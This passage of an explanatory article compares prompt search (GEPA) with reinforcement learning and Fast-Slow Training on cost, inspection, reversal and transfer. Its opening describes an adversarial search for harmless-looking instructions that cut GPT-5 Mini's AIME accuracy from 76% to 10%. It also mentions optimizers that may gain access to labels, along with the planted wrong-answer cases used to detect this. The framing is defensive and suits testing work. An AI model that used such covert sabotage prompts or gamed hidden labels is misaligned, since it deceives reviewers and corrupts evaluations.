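A reviewer can read a prompt and may notice a copied test answer or an instruction to use certain phrases, but reading it doesn't reliably show how it will affect the model's output. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's reward to search for instructions that would lower accuracy without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt added harmless facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead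 of a number.

Limiting the length of each edit is a weak substitute for a KL penalty, since one line can change behaviour a great deal. Wahi recommends keeping a set of test cases hidden from the optimizer and scoring some of the results with a different judge. He also describes planting a few cases whose official answer is deliberately wrong. If a system gives that answer, it may have gained access to the labels, and someone should investigate.

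### What each method costs

Searching for a prompt is usually much cheaper than training. Running GEPA on all six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86. On CodeIO, 1,100 steps of reinforcement learning at 163 seconds each take about 50 hours on a machine with eight H100 GPUs.

Fast-Slow Training runs prompt search in addition to reinforcement learning, but it needs fewer training steps. On CodeIO and HoVer-hard, it matched the best result of reinforcement learning in a third of the steps and with about half the rollouts, including those used by GEPA. On maths, it needed only 16% fewer rollouts. Each CodeIO step took twice as long, so total time on that task fell by about a third. The calls to GPT-5.2 cost less than $10 per run.

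A learned prompt also adds to the cost of every later call. If it is 1,000 tokens longer than the original and input tokens cost $0.40 per million, a million calls cost an extra $400. If training would give equally good results without the prompt but costs $2,000 more than the search, it recovers the difference after five million calls. Many providers charge less for text that repeats from call to call, which raises the number of calls needed. Instructions are often shorter than worked examples, and so cheaper to run. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than those of MIPROv2, an optimizer that also adds examples.

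| | Prompt search | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Permission to call the model | The weights, or a provider's training service |
| Cost of later calls | Higher if the prompt is longer | No added prompt |
| Inspection | Anyone can read the change, but its effects need testing | Only tests of behaviour show the effects |
| Reversal | Restore the old text | Reload an old checkpoint or remove the adapter |
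| Moving to another model | Test the same text again | Usually train again |

Reinforcement learning requires access to a model's weights, which the developers of many leading models don't release, so prompt search is often the practical choice. A prompt written for one model can also improve another. The prompts that GEPA produced for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.03 to 62.03, compared with 65.22 for prompts produced for GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

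Fast-Slow Training loses some of this flexibility because the prompt and the weights adapt to each other. When Tiwari and colleagues gave their trained HoVer-hard model a prompt written for the original model, its accuracy fell from 21.2% to 17.9%. A team using this method should store each checkpoint with its prompt and retest the pair whenever either changes.
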